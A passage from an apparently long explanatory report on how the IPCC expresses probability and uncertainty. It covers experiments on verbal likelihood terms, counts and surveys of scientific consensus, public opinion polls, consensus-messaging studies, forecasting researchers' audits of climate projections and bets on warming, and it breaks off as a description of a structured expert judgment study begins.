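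The players still scored more points with the positive words, but that result depends on the scoring. In every 100 decisions, the positive words prevented about 5 missed evacuations. Each one prevented was worth 70 points, the difference between losing 50 and earning 20, so the gain was about 350. The positive words also led to about 14 more needless evacuations, which lost players 70 points in total. If each needless evacuation had lost them more than 25 points, they would have scored more with the IPCC's terms. The game also set the frequency of landslides at the top of each term's range, so an "unlikely" one happened a third of the time, which rewarded caution. The experiment is good evidence that wording changes what people do, but it can't show which wording leads to better decisions in general.

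### Words against numbers when money is at stake

*Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) tested whether words cause problems beyond misreading, by checking whether people who read a term correctly act as if they had seen the number. Each of 200 people in the UK received five lottery tickets that would pay either £2 or nothing, and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Fifty-one people saw the chance of winning as a number, and the other 149 saw it as an IPCC term.

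Bodenberger and Thommes studied how people value a ticket with a 75% chance of winning, which is worth 150 pence on average. People who saw the number wanted 154 pence for it, and people who saw "likely" wanted 140. Some of that gap might arise because people read "likely" as 69% on average. But when the researchers compared only people who had read it as about 75%, and allowed for age and sex, the gap grew to 23 pence. The gap was 14 pence for "about as likely as not" compared with 50%. They found no clear difference for the lowest and highest probabilities.

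One explanation is that a reader who guesses that a term means 75% still can't be sure of it, and people generally pay less for a bet when they don't know the odds. If so, teaching the public the IPCC's table would not remove the whole effect.

This is a single experiment, though, and only 61 people saw the word "likely" in its comparison. The result is also hard to apply to climate change. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research in which people disliked unknown odds mainly when they could win something, while most IPCC findings are about harm. The experiment also used exact numbers, whereas the IPCC would print a range such as 66–100%, which leaves some doubt about the odds.

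### One finding in three formats

In 2007 the IPCC judged it very unlikely that the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north, would change abruptly this century. The table gives a shortened version of the IPCC's statement in three formats.

| Format | Sentence | Likely effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Term only | An abrupt change this century is very unlikely. | Many take the chance to be about a third. Few give an answer of 10% or less. |
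| Term and number | An abrupt change this century is very unlikely (0–10%). | The typical reading falls to about 17%, and about twice as many answers are in the official range. Some readers may still suspect that scientists disagree. |
| Positive term and number | There is a very small probability (0–10%) of an abrupt change this century. | The probability reading is about the same as in the second format. Readers think more about the possibility and are more willing to prepare for it, sometimes needlessly. |

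The first two predictions come from direct tests of "very unlikely" in 2009 and 2014. The third is less certain because it combines separate results for positive words and for numbers, and because the 2025 experiments on disagreement mostly used "unlikely".

The third format looks best for an outcome this damaging, because being unprepared would probably be far worse than preparing unnecessarily. However, the IPCC normally leaves it to governments to judge which mistake would be worse. The second format is the safer general rule because it changes the least and has the most evidence supporting it.

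### The case for words

Most people would rather express uncertainty in words, because words feel natural and an exact number can suggest more precision than anyone has. If three authors put the chance of an outcome at 91%, 95% and 98%, they can all agree to call it "very likely", while reporting 95% would hide their disagreement.

This is a good argument against exact numbers but a weak one against ranges, because "very likely (90–100%)" is no more precise than "very likely" is meant to be. Words alone also add vagueness. Budescu and colleagues doubt that any IPCC author who wrote "very likely" had a probability below 70% in mind, yet a quarter of their volunteers interpreted it that way. Authors who know more can give a narrower range, and readers respond with narrower estimates. When the 2009 experiment gave a range 5 percentage points wide for "very likely", people's own ranges were about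 half as wide as when it gave the official one.

It is also mostly speakers who prefer words to numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes cite several studies in which listeners preferred numbers. Forecasters who use vague words keep more credibility after a mistake, which benefits them but not the reader.

Experts can get used to attaching numbers to their forecasts. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where from 2004 to 2011 an official named Barnes encouraged analysts to put a figure such as "1/10" after each verbal forecast. The analysts resisted at first because they thought the figures would look like scientific measurements, but they later accepted them. Barnes reported that using the figures made the analysts pay closer attention to their judgements.

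### What the IPCC has adopted

Budescu took three proposals to an IPCC meeting on communication in Oslo in February 2016. He wanted the IPCC to put a number beside every likelihood term, set non-overlapping ranges that match ordinary usage, and let authors narrow a range when the evidence allows.

AR6, which began to appear five years later, made none of these proposals a general rule. It kept the overlapping ranges, and its Summary for Policymakers defined the terms in a footnote, as earlier summaries had. The IPCC does now give both ends of each range, so "very likely" means 90–100% instead of "greater than 90%", but it made that change in its 2010 guidance, before Budescu's proposals. That guidance, which still appears to apply in the seventh assessment, allows numbers but does not require them.

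The IPCC has practical reasons to hesitate about printing numbers in brackets after its probability terms. Its summaries are already dense with graded terms, and the brackets would make them harder to read. The numbers would also not help with confidence levels, which have no numerical values.

Journalists can add the numbers themselves. In 2013, the IPCC said it was "extremely likely" that people were the main cause of recent warming. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* gave the probability in their coverage, but according to Mother Jones, an ABC News report used the phrase without explaining it.

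## Telling people about uncertainty and agreement

Clearer wording can close only part of the gap between expert and public opinion, because someone can know that "extremely likely" means at least 95% and still not believe the finding. Researchers have measured what share of climate scientists and of the public think people are causing global warming. They have also tested whether hearing about the scientists' agreement, or about the uncertainty, changes people's minds.

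### How many climate scientists agree

The best-known figure for scientific agreement, 97%, comes from a count of research papers. For *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) had volunteers rate 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 on their position on the cause of warming. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing who wrote it. About 33% of the abstracts endorsed human causes, 0.7% rejected them, 0.3% described the cause as uncertain and 66% took no position. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97% endorsed human causes.

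The volunteers came from Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate science, and the two ratings of an abstract's position initially differed a third of the time. As a check, Cook and colleagues asked 8,547 authors to rate their own papers, and 14% replied. By these authors' ratings, 97.2% of the papers that took a position endorsed human-caused warming, as did more than half of the papers with neutral abstracts. The low response rate is a weakness, but the replies make it unlikely that the volunteers greatly exaggerated the agreement.

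The economist Richard Tol disputed the method in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), objecting that Cook's team had not tested for systematic differences between raters and had left many abstracts unaccounted for. Tol had earlier calculated a somewhat lower level of agreement, and Cook's team answered in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014) that his calculation had created about 300 nonexistent rejections. Adding these to the roughly 4,000 papers that took a position would lower the agreement to about 90%. Tol accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causes, so the dispute was over a few percentage points.

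Papers that take no position are harder to count. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, rated a random 3,000 of the 88,125 climate papers they found from 2012 to 2020. They discarded 282 that were not about climate science itself, and found four sceptical papers among the other 2,718. The table shows how much the result depends on the counting rule.

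| Counting rule | Papers that agree | Papers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count silence as agreement | 2,714 | 2,718 | 99.9% |
| Leave out silent papers | 845 | 849 | 99.5% |
| Count only papers that say whether people are the main cause | 19 | 20 | 95% |
| Count silence as a failure to agree | 845 | 2,718 | 31% |

Lynas and colleagues prefer the first rule. They argue that geologists rarely restate their belief in plate tectonics, and that researchers who doubted human-caused warming would be unlikely to keep publishing studies of its effects without raising the question. In *Ninety-Nine Percent?*, Dentelski, Damari and colleagues object to counting neutral papers as agreement. Their objection is reasonable, since a biologist can study how fish respond to warmer water without any view on what warmed it. But leaving out the neutral papers barely changes the result. The 31% is a poor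 measure of doubt, because using it that way means counting that biologist as a dissenter.

A more important limit, shown in the third row, is that most of the papers that agree say or imply that people are causing warming, without saying that people have caused most of it. Only 20 papers in the sample addressed that stronger claim in their abstracts, too few for a precise percentage.

Lynas and colleagues also searched specifically for sceptical papers. They used software to score all 88,125 papers on words, such as "cosmic" and "rays", common in the sceptical papers from Cook's count. They then read the 1,000 abstracts with the highest scores and found that 28 were sceptical.

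Surveying scientists directly avoids the problem of papers that state no position on the cause of warming. For *Consensus revisited* (2021), Myers, Doran and colleagues invited 10,929 earth scientists to take a survey, and 2,780 replied. Between 91% and 100% agreed that people are causing global warming, depending on how much expertise the researchers required. Of the 153 respondents whose publication records confirmed their climate expertise, all but two said the warming was mostly due to human activity. Everyone who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years agreed.

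Three quarters of the scientists did not reply, and a critic could argue that doubters find it harder to publish and so are less likely to qualify as experts. But surveys with different methods have produced similar results. *Consensus on consensus* (2016) brings together six studies, which found that 90% to 100% of publishing climate scientists agree on the cause of the warming. Experts still differ a good deal on climate sensitivity and on how fast the ice sheets will melt.

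### What the public believes

Estimates of how many Americans accept that people are the main cause of climate change range from under 40% to almost 60%. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) found that 48% said in March 2026 that the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Another 22% blamed natural patterns, 12% saw no solid evidence of warming and 17% were unsure. A month later, Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) found that 59% blamed mostly human activity. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 59% thought the climate was changing because of human activity.

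Three other surveys let people choose a mixture of human and natural causes. Two are polls by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Most Americans have been affected by extreme heat this year* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports the poll on heat, and the National Center for Science Education describes the one on energy in *Acceptance of human-driven climate change remains steady in the U.S. population*. The third is a long-running survey by Muhlenberg College (2025). All three asked about causes only if people had said warming was real, so their published percentages are higher than the shares of all respondents. In the heat poll, 66% said climate change was happening, and 57% of those attributed it mostly or entirely to human activity, which is 38% of all adults. The table converts the other two results in the same way.

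| Survey | Could people choose a mixture? | Adults who mainly blame people |
|---|---|---|
| Yale and George Mason, April 2026 | No | 59% |
| YouGov, February 2026 | No | 59% |
| Pew, March 2026 | No | 48% |
| Muhlenberg, autumn 2025 | Yes | 43% |
| AP-NORC energy survey, 2026 | Yes | 40% |
| AP-NORC heat survey, 2026 | Yes | 38% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the answers each survey offered. About a fifth of all adults in the heat survey said human and natural causes were equally responsible, and many of them would have had to choose one or the other in other surveys. Small changes over time deserve little weight for a similar reason. In the heat survey, the share who believe climate change is happening fell from 73% to 66% in a year, but in the energy survey, also from 2026, it was 74%.

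Americans' views on the cause of climate change differ much more by party than they have changed over time. Pew Research Center found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans, counting people who lean towards each party, said it was caused mostly by human activity. The national figure has stayed between 45% and 53% since 2016, and the IPCC's firmer statement about human influence in 2021 had no visible effect on it.

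Worrying about climate change is different from holding a belief about its causes. In *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, Jones (2026) reports for the polling company Gallup that 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change in 2026, close to the 2020 peak of 46%.

The newest international surveys mostly cover people's views on the danger of climate change and on action against it. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Hidden Consensus on Climate Change* (2026), interviewers in 140 countries asked about the threat to people in each country over the next 20 years and, for the first time, how seriously people thought others took it. Gallup lists the United States among the countries where the two answers differed most. Big Think's *More people care about climate change than you think* reports that most people in every country support climate action but underestimate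 how many others do. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people who believe individuals need to act has fallen in all 26 countries surveyed. None of these results shows how many people accept that humans are the cause of climate change.

### What people think scientists believe

In April 2026, 54% of Americans (compared with 57% in November 2025) told the Yale and George Mason researchers that most scientists think global warming is happening. A quarter thought there was a lot of disagreement among scientists, and 19% did not know enough to say. This question probably makes people look better informed than they are, because it leaves out the cause of the warming. Lynas and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew survey in which only 27% of American adults said that almost all scientists agreed on human causes.

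Europeans underestimate the agreement too. King's College London's *Public hugely underestimate scientific consensus on climate change* describes a survey of more than 12,000 people in six countries, which is older than the American surveys. British respondents guessed on average that 65% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. PERITIA, the research project behind the survey, gives an average of 68% for all six countries. King's College compares these guesses with 99.9%, a figure that comes from the most generous way of counting papers. Even the lowest figures from expert surveys are more than 20 points above these guesses.

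The gap was much smaller in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), where the average guess was 85% before anyone saw a message. British participants guessed 89%, compared with 65% in the European survey. The difference is probably due to who took part, since the researchers recruited through social media and 68% of their participants had a university degree. The European figures are therefore a better guide to what the general public thinks, while the 27-country results are more useful for comparing groups that saw different messages.

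### Lack of knowledge and political identity

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason for public doubt about climate science. If it were, people with more education should be closer to the scientists' view, but Pew's 2026 figures show this pattern only among Democrats. Of Democrats with a postgraduate degree, 90% attribute climate change mostly to human activity, compared with 63% of those who did not go beyond high school. Among Republicans, the share is about one in five at every level of education. Republicans with postgraduate degrees are more likely than those with the least education to attribute it to natural patterns (48% to 29%).

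Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2012. They tested 1,540 American adults on scientific knowledge and numerical reasoning, and asked about their values and how dangerous they thought climate change was. People with the highest scores disagreed the most. Among those who favoured equality and collective action, people who knew more science saw more danger, while among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, people who knew more science saw less.

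Kahan's explanation is that people protect their standing in their own group. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but people who hold an opinion their group rejects can lose friends or the respect of colleagues. Using their intelligence to defend the group's beliefs is therefore sensible in a narrow sense.

The survey pattern does not prove this, because educated Republicans and Democrats may both be trying to get the right answer but relying on different news and trusting different people. Kahan and colleagues published better evidence in 2011. In their experiment, they showed people a fictional scientist with excellent qualifications and varied whether he considered climate change a serious risk. People were much more willing to call him an expert when his conclusion matched the usual view in their own group. Someone who judges experts this way can sincerely believe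 that most real experts are on their side. But the experiment can't fully separate loyalty from ordinary reasoning, since anyone who is confident of a fact has some reason to doubt an expert who denies it.

Republicans' views on the cause of climate change also differ by age, so party alone doesn't determine them. About 40% of those under 30 blame mostly human activity, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over.

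### Campaigns to create doubt, and balanced news

Some organisations tried to make the public think scientists disagreed. Cook and colleagues describe a $510,000 campaign that the Western Fuels Association, a coal industry group, ran in 1991 to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)", using dissenting scientists as spokesmen. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced such efforts in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt* and found that a few physicists who disputed the evidence on global warming had earlier disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole or tobacco. One was Frederick Seitz, the critic of the IPCC's 1995 report, who had overseen medical research funding for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds.

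The documents are good evidence of what the campaigners intended, but they cannot show how much of today's doubt the campaigns caused. A 2017 experiment on 2,167 Americans by Sander van der Linden and colleagues gives some idea of how such material works. Some participants were told that 97% of climate scientists agree, which raised their estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. Others saw a real petition on which thousands of supposed scientists denied that people were disrupting the climate, and their estimates fell by about 9 points. People who saw both hardly changed their estimates. A warning beforehand that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the original gain, and a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two thirds.

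The petition could therefore cancel the effect of an accurate message just by making scientists appear divided, without persuading anyone that they were wrong. However, the experiment measured opinions within minutes, while people outside a laboratory see such claims repeatedly from sources they already like or dislike.

Journalists can create the same impression without meaning to. If a programme interviews one scientist who accepts human-caused warming and one who rejects it, the audience sees a field that looks split 50 to 50 instead of 97 to 3. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002, and reported in 2004 that just over half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes. Later work cited by Cook and colleagues suggests that quality newspapers in the United States and Britain had improved by 2006, while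 British tabloids had not.

Balanced reporting probably helped to create the doubt, but it explains less well why the doubt has lasted. The quality press had begun to change its reporting well before 2016, yet American opinion on the cause of global warming has hardly moved since then. Lack of attention may matter more now. In 2026 only 39% of Americans said they heard about global warming in the media at least once a month, down from a peak of 57%, and 17% said they heard people they knew talk about it that often. The public also tends to read "very likely" as a much lower probability than the IPCC intends, which may add to the doubt, as may publicity about errors in IPCC reports. Neither would explain why the parties are so far apart.

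### Admitting uncertainty

Scientists who worry about organised efforts to spread doubt may be tempted to say less about what they don't know. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust them less. They ran five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that it was uncertain and could be higher or lower.

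People noticed the uncertainty, but it had little effect on their trust in the figure or its source. Where trust did fall slightly, it was mostly because the uncertainty was expressed in words. For AR6's estimate of human-caused warming, this suggests that "1.07°C (between 0.8°C and 1.3°C)" is less likely to reduce trust than "about 1.07°C, although this is uncertain", possibly because the range shows how far off the number might be and readers don't have to guess.

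Lauren Howe and colleagues looked more closely at such limits in 2019. They showed a nationally representative sample of Americans a prediction of how far global warming would raise the sea, in one of these forms:

| What people read | Effect on trust and acceptance, compared with the best estimate alone |
|---|---|
| Best estimate and worst case | No clear gain |
| Best estimate, best case and worst case | Higher |
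| The same, plus a statement that storm surges make the full effects impossible to predict | The gain disappeared |

People trusted the scientists more when given both an upper and a lower limit, perhaps because this showed that the scientists had considered being wrong in either direction. The extra trust disappeared when people were also told that part of the problem had no limit, but trust did not clearly fall below the level for a single number stated confidently.

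The IPCC has this problem when it reports on ice sheets. AR6 gives a low-confidence figure for the sea-level rise they could cause, which may help with trust as well as planning, though Howe's team did not test wording like it. Leaving the risk out to win trust would be a mistake, because anyone building a sea wall needs to know about it.

Telling people that experts disagree seems to damage trust more than giving them a range of numbers. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on communicating scientific uncertainty in 2020 and found that error ranges and probabilities usually had no effect or a positive one, while reports of conflict among scientists tended to reduce trust and belief. An IPCC author can therefore be open about how wide a range is, but should make clear when scientists agree on it.

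### Telling people that scientists agree

John Cook argued in Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* that people who think scientists disagree will want to wait until the scientists have worked it out. Van der Linden and colleagues turned this idea into the gateway belief model in 2015. According to the model, someone who learns how many scientists agree becomes more convinced that climate change is real and human-caused, and worries about it more, and these changes increase their support for public action.

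In their first test, with about 1,100 Americans, being told that 97% of climate scientists agree raised people's estimates of the agreement by about 13 percentage points. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more convinced of climate change and more supportive of action on it.

Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and objected that the experiment did not support the rest of the chain. People who had read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The correlation between the changes could have another cause. For example, some participants may try to give the answers they think researchers want, which would raise both their estimate of agreement and their stated support. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the model predicts small, indirect effects, which a sample of that size could easily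 miss.

In 2019 van der Linden's group gave that reply a fair test by repeating the experiment with a larger sample of 6,301 Americans. This time the message increased support for public action, as well as belief and worry, and conservatives moved towards the consensus more than liberals did. This answers Kahan's claim that the message had no effect on beliefs. It does not fully answer the objection to the chain, because the researchers randomly assigned only the message and not the beliefs that are supposed to follow it.

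The 27-country test is broader, with 10,527 participants on six continents. A control group read an unrelated message. A second group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A third group also read that 88% agree climate change is a crisis, a figure from a survey of IPCC authors.

The researchers reported the effects in standard deviations, which are hard to picture, so the table shows how many of every 100 people who read the 97% message would score higher than the middle person in the control group. If the message had no effect, the number would be 50. The conversion assumes that answers follow a bell curve.

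| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | Out of 100 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68 | 66–70 |
| Belief that people are the cause | 0.10 | 54 | 52–56 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52 | 50–55 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52 | 50–54 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51 | 49–53 |

The effect is smaller for beliefs less directly related to the message. People's estimate of agreement rose by roughly 8 percentage points, judging by how much their first guesses varied. That is the least surprising result, since people who have just read "97%" may simply be remembering it when asked for a percentage. The change in belief about the cause is better evidence of persuasion, but it is small. Applied to Pew's figure for the United States, it would raise the share of adults who mainly blame people from 48% to about 52%, if everyone read the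 message and the effect lasted. That increase is much smaller than the 54-point difference between the parties.

Adding the 88% figure did not change people's belief in a crisis, worry or support for action. They had already guessed 84% on average, so there was little to correct. Agreement of 88% also leaves more visible dissent than 97% does.

The message did not backfire among people on the political right or those who distrusted climate scientists. They corrected their estimates more than others did, mostly because their first guesses were lower. This counts against the strongest version of Kahan's theory, in which such people would reject the message or move further away from it. But if a left-leaning and a right-leaning person both first guessed 75%, the left-leaning one was likely to raise their estimate more, so identity and trust still seem to affect how much of the message people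 accept.

Two earlier meta-analyses, cited in the 27-country test, combined the results of many experiments and found similar effects. In the table's units, telling people about the consensus raised their estimate of the agreement from 50 to about 71, and their beliefs and worry from 50 to 54 or 55. The effect on estimates is still detectable after days or weeks. It weakens as people become familiar with the message, so repeating the message to the same audience should bring smaller gains.

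Kahan also objected that campaigners have publicised the consensus for years and public opinion has hardly changed. The Pew figures fit this, but they are weak evidence of how people respond when they read the message, which the experiments test. Many Americans rarely hear about global warming and never see the message, and those who do may also hear that scientists disagree.

### Support for policies, and behaviour

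People who think scientists agree are also more likely to support climate policies, but convincing people that scientists agree has little measurable effect on their support. The 27-country test found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action. One of the two meta-analyses also found no effect on policy support from consensus messages or the other messages it covered. The positive result from van der Linden's American replication is therefore an exception, though a very small effect remains possible.

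A person can accept the science and still object to a carbon tax over its cost or fairness, or because other countries might not follow. Information about the cause of warming does not address any of those objections.

Behaviour is even harder to change. In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action, including a message about the scientific consensus, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer to people's own lives strengthened beliefs the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6%. The researchers also gave people a tedious task and arranged for trees to be planted if they completed it. None of the 11 methods made people do more of the task, and several made them do less.

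## What forecasting researchers conclude

Some researchers study forecasting in general, from company sales to elections, to find out which methods predict best. A few of them have judged climate projections, including the IPCC's, by the standards they apply to other forecasts. They have been more critical than most climate scientists, though they also disagree with one another.

### The 2007 audit

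In *Global Warming* (2007), Kesten Green of Monash University and Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School audited the IPCC's fourth assessment report (AR4) against a checklist of 140 forecasting principles from a handbook Armstrong had edited. They first asked 240 people, mostly IPCC authors and reviewers, where to find the most credible forecasts of global temperature. Of the 51 who gave useful answers, about 30 named the IPCC's report.

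Green and Armstrong then each read the report's chapter on evaluating climate models and scored the methods it described, from –2 (breaks the principle) to +2 (follows it). Their average scores were –1.37 and –1.35. After settling their differences, they reported these counts:

| Principles | Number |
|---|---|
| On the checklist | 140 |
| Relevant to climate forecasts | 127 |
| Relevant, but with too little information to score | 38 |
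| Scored | 89 |
| Clearly violated | 60 |
| Apparently violated | 12 |
| Not violated | 17 |

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong concluded in 2007 that the IPCC's projections were scientists' opinions expressed in mathematics, and that a forecast of warming deserved no more belief than one of cooling. They based this partly on the poor record of experts in other fields. Philip Tetlock had collected over 82,000 forecasts from 284 political and economic commentators, who were barely more accurate than non-experts and less accurate than simple rules.

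The counts are less exact than they look. Both men had helped develop the scoring software, and when they published the audit, nobody had accepted their invitation to repeat it. By their own account, strong evidence supports only 31 of the 140 principles. The 60 clear violations include using significance tests and root-mean-square errors, which are routine in most sciences. They also audited only one chapter, and the projections are in a different one.

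Gavin Schmidt (2007) replied in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* that the two had apparently consulted none of the modelling groups and had missed most of the testing. They had marked the models down for a lack of tests on data not used to build them, but Schmidt pointed to the Pinatubo forecast, Hansen's early projections and simulations of the last ice age. These are good examples, although the temperature record is a weak test of any model tuned to it. Schmidt also scored the audit against six mock principles and reported an average of –1.66, but the six scores average –1.33.

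### "No change" as the forecast to beat

Most usefully, Green and Armstrong demanded that a complicated forecast be more accurate than a simple one. They chose "no change" as the simple forecast because, in research on company sales, it had been more accurate than forecasts that extended a very uncertain trend. This argument for "no change" is weaker for global temperature, because scientists know the main cause of the trend and can measure how that cause is growing.

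*Benchmark Forecasts for Climate Change*, co-written by Willie Soon, reports that no-change forecasts since 1850 were wrong by an average of 0.18°C after 20 years and 0.24°C after 50. It argues that errors this small leave little room for a better method to improve on them. But greenhouse gas forcing grew slowly for much of that period. If the world warms by 0.2°C a decade, a no-change forecast will be wrong by 0.4°C after 20 years and 1°C after 50.

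*Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (2009) reported that projections at the IPCC's rate had errors more than seven times as large as those of a forecast of no change. It got this result by applying a rate of 0.03°C a year to the years from 1851 to 1975, when forcing was growing much more slowly. No climate model would have projected that much warming for those years. For real projections, the average skill score that Hausfather and colleagues found corresponds to errors about a third as large as those of a no-change forecast.

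Two other forecasting researchers, Fildes and Kourentzes, ran a fairer test in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (2011). They agreed that the IPCC had offered too little evidence of forecast accuracy. They compared a forecast of no change with several statistical methods and with a climate model from Britain's Hadley Centre. The climate model started each run from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere. The statistical methods used only data from before each forecast began, while the climate model also used later greenhouse gas levels. The table gives average errors in °C for the forecast years.

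| Method | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 10 years ahead, 1948–2007 | 20 years ahead, 2002–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Extending the recent trend | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Neural network, temperature only | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Neural network with CO₂ emissions | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Average of the statistical methods | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Hadley Centre model | 0.13 | – | – |

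Forecasting no change did much worse than the climate model, but three of the statistical methods did better than both. Over one to four years, however, the climate model beat them all. Extending the trend worked well after 1992 because the warming was steady. Over the longer period, which includes decades with little warming, extending the trend did worse than forecasting no change. The climate model's 16 ten-year forecasts started in consecutive years and overlap so much that they amount to only two or three independent tests.

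A good score on past data did not guarantee a good forecast. The neural network (a flexible curve-fitting program) that used only temperatures was among the most accurate methods in the test, yet it predicted that 2027 would be 0.35°C cooler than 2007. The network that also used carbon dioxide emissions predicted 0.35°C of warming. Recent temperatures have almost ruled out the cooling prediction. Fildes and Kourentzes argue that past accuracy is not enough when carbon dioxide is rising beyond anything in the record, and that a model also needs a sound physical basis.

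Climate models did far worse for single places. At six weather stations, the average of several models had ten-year errors 2.7 times as large as those of a forecast of no change. Part of the error may be a constant offset, since a grid box can be warmer or cooler than a station inside it, and the runs did not start from observed conditions. The result is still a good reason not to use raw model output to plan for one city.

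*Testing the historic tracking of climate models* (2016) applied a stricter test to hindcasts from 22 models. The simulated temperatures were highly correlated with the observed ones, but the errors drifted instead of returning to zero, so every model failed. A model that warms 20% too fast will fail this test if the record is long enough, even though it predicts much better than a forecast of no change.

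### Why the IPCC's probabilities are hard to check

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Checking this takes many outcomes. A forecaster who always says 90% but is right only 75% of the time has a 53% chance of getting at least eight of the first ten forecasts right, which would look respectable. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that well 93% of the time. After 100 forecasts, the two would typically have 75 and 90 right, and it would rarely be hard to tell them apart.

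Green and Armstrong, who otherwise put little trust in experts' predictions, make an exception for weather forecasts up to five days ahead, because forecasters soon learn how accurate they were and why. A weather forecaster can check forecasts against 100 outcomes in a few months, while a scientist who projects 20-year averages gets only five outcomes a century. Those five are not independent, since a wrong estimate of climate sensitivity or aerosol cooling would affect them all.

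For many projections, a fair score depends partly on an uncertain correction for errors in the assumed forcing. That forcing was clearly too strong or too weak in eight of the 17 old projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined. Nobody will ever observe equilibrium climate sensitivity directly, because carbon dioxide will not double and then stay fixed for centuries. Researchers could score the IPCC's graded findings about the next decade or two, but many of those findings would be right or wrong together.

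### Bets on the climate

A bet is a crude test of a forecast, but it makes both sides state exactly what they expect. In 2007 Armstrong challenged Al Gore, the former US vice-president, to a ten-year bet, which Gore declined. According to Wharton Magazine's *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming*, Armstrong would have forecast no long-term trend, and Gore could have chosen a forecast from any climate model.

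Armstrong kept score anyway, using warming of 3°C a century to represent Gore's position. The forecast closer to a satellite record of air temperature won each month. Armstrong had told Econlib (2007) that the bet was about the size of the errors, not the direction of change. Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says* reported that the forecast of no change was closer in more months from 2008 to 2017, although the warming forecast did better in the last two years.

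Gavin Schmidt (2021), in *Don't climate bet against the house*, objected that AR4 had projected about 0.2°C a decade, not 0.3°C. The bet compared forecasts of 0 and 0.3°C a decade, so Gore won a month only if the temperature was above their midpoint, which rose by 0.15°C a decade. If the world had warmed at exactly 0.2°C a decade, the temperature would have been only 0.05°C above the midpoint after ten years. Ordinary monthly fluctuations are larger than that, so Gore could have lost even if the IPCC's projection had been exactly right. According to Schmidt, the same satellite record showed warming of more than 0.3°C a decade from 2007 to 2020.

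Other people did bet. The table lists five bets described by Schmidt and by HuffPost's *Betting on Climate*. The person who expected warming is listed first in each.

| Bet | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| James Hansen and Hugh Ellsaesser, 1989: a new temperature record within three years | $100 | 1990 set a record, and Ellsaesser paid |
| James Annan and two Russian scientists, 2005: 2012–2017 warmer than 1998–2003 | $10,000 | Annan won but had not been paid by 2021 |
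| Richard Grossman and Roger Cohen, 2008: 2017 warmer than 2007 | $5,000 | Cohen conceded early |
| Dana Nuccitelli and Rob Honeycutt against Pierre Gosselin and his readers: 2011–2020 warmer than 2001–2010 | Gifts to charity | The warmer decade won; some losers paid and many did not |
| Zeke Hausfather and Joe Bastardi: each year at least 0.1°C above or below the previous decade's average | A dinner a year | Hausfather won four or five dinners |

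The same long-term warming accounts for nearly all of these five successes, so they are not independent. They are good evidence that the direction of change is predictable over a decade, but weak evidence that the IPCC projects the amount correctly.

Some predictions of faster change also failed. William Connolley, a former climate modeller, won several bets against people who expected Arctic summer sea ice to collapse, mostly by assuming that it would keep shrinking along its existing trend. Climate models have produced bad forecasts too. In 2008 Noel Keenlyside and colleagues used a model that started from estimated ocean conditions to forecast a temporary global cooling. Several climate scientists offered them a bet, which they did not accept. RealClimate's *And the winner is…* (2015) reported that the forecast had failed.

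The odds people ask for can show what they believe before anyone knows the result. According to Schmidt, the climate scientist Richard Lindzen would bet on cooling only at odds so long that they implied a fairly mainstream view. For example, a bettor who demands $50 in winnings for every $1 staked breaks even if the chance of cooling is about 2%.

### Questioning experts formally

When neither models nor past outcomes can settle a question, researchers can test the experts themselves. The IPCC's guidance suggests that authors write down private estimates to avoid groupthink, but it does not ask them to show how accurate their estimates usually are. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, did this for the ice sheets, the largest source of uncertainty about future sea level. They worked in several steps:

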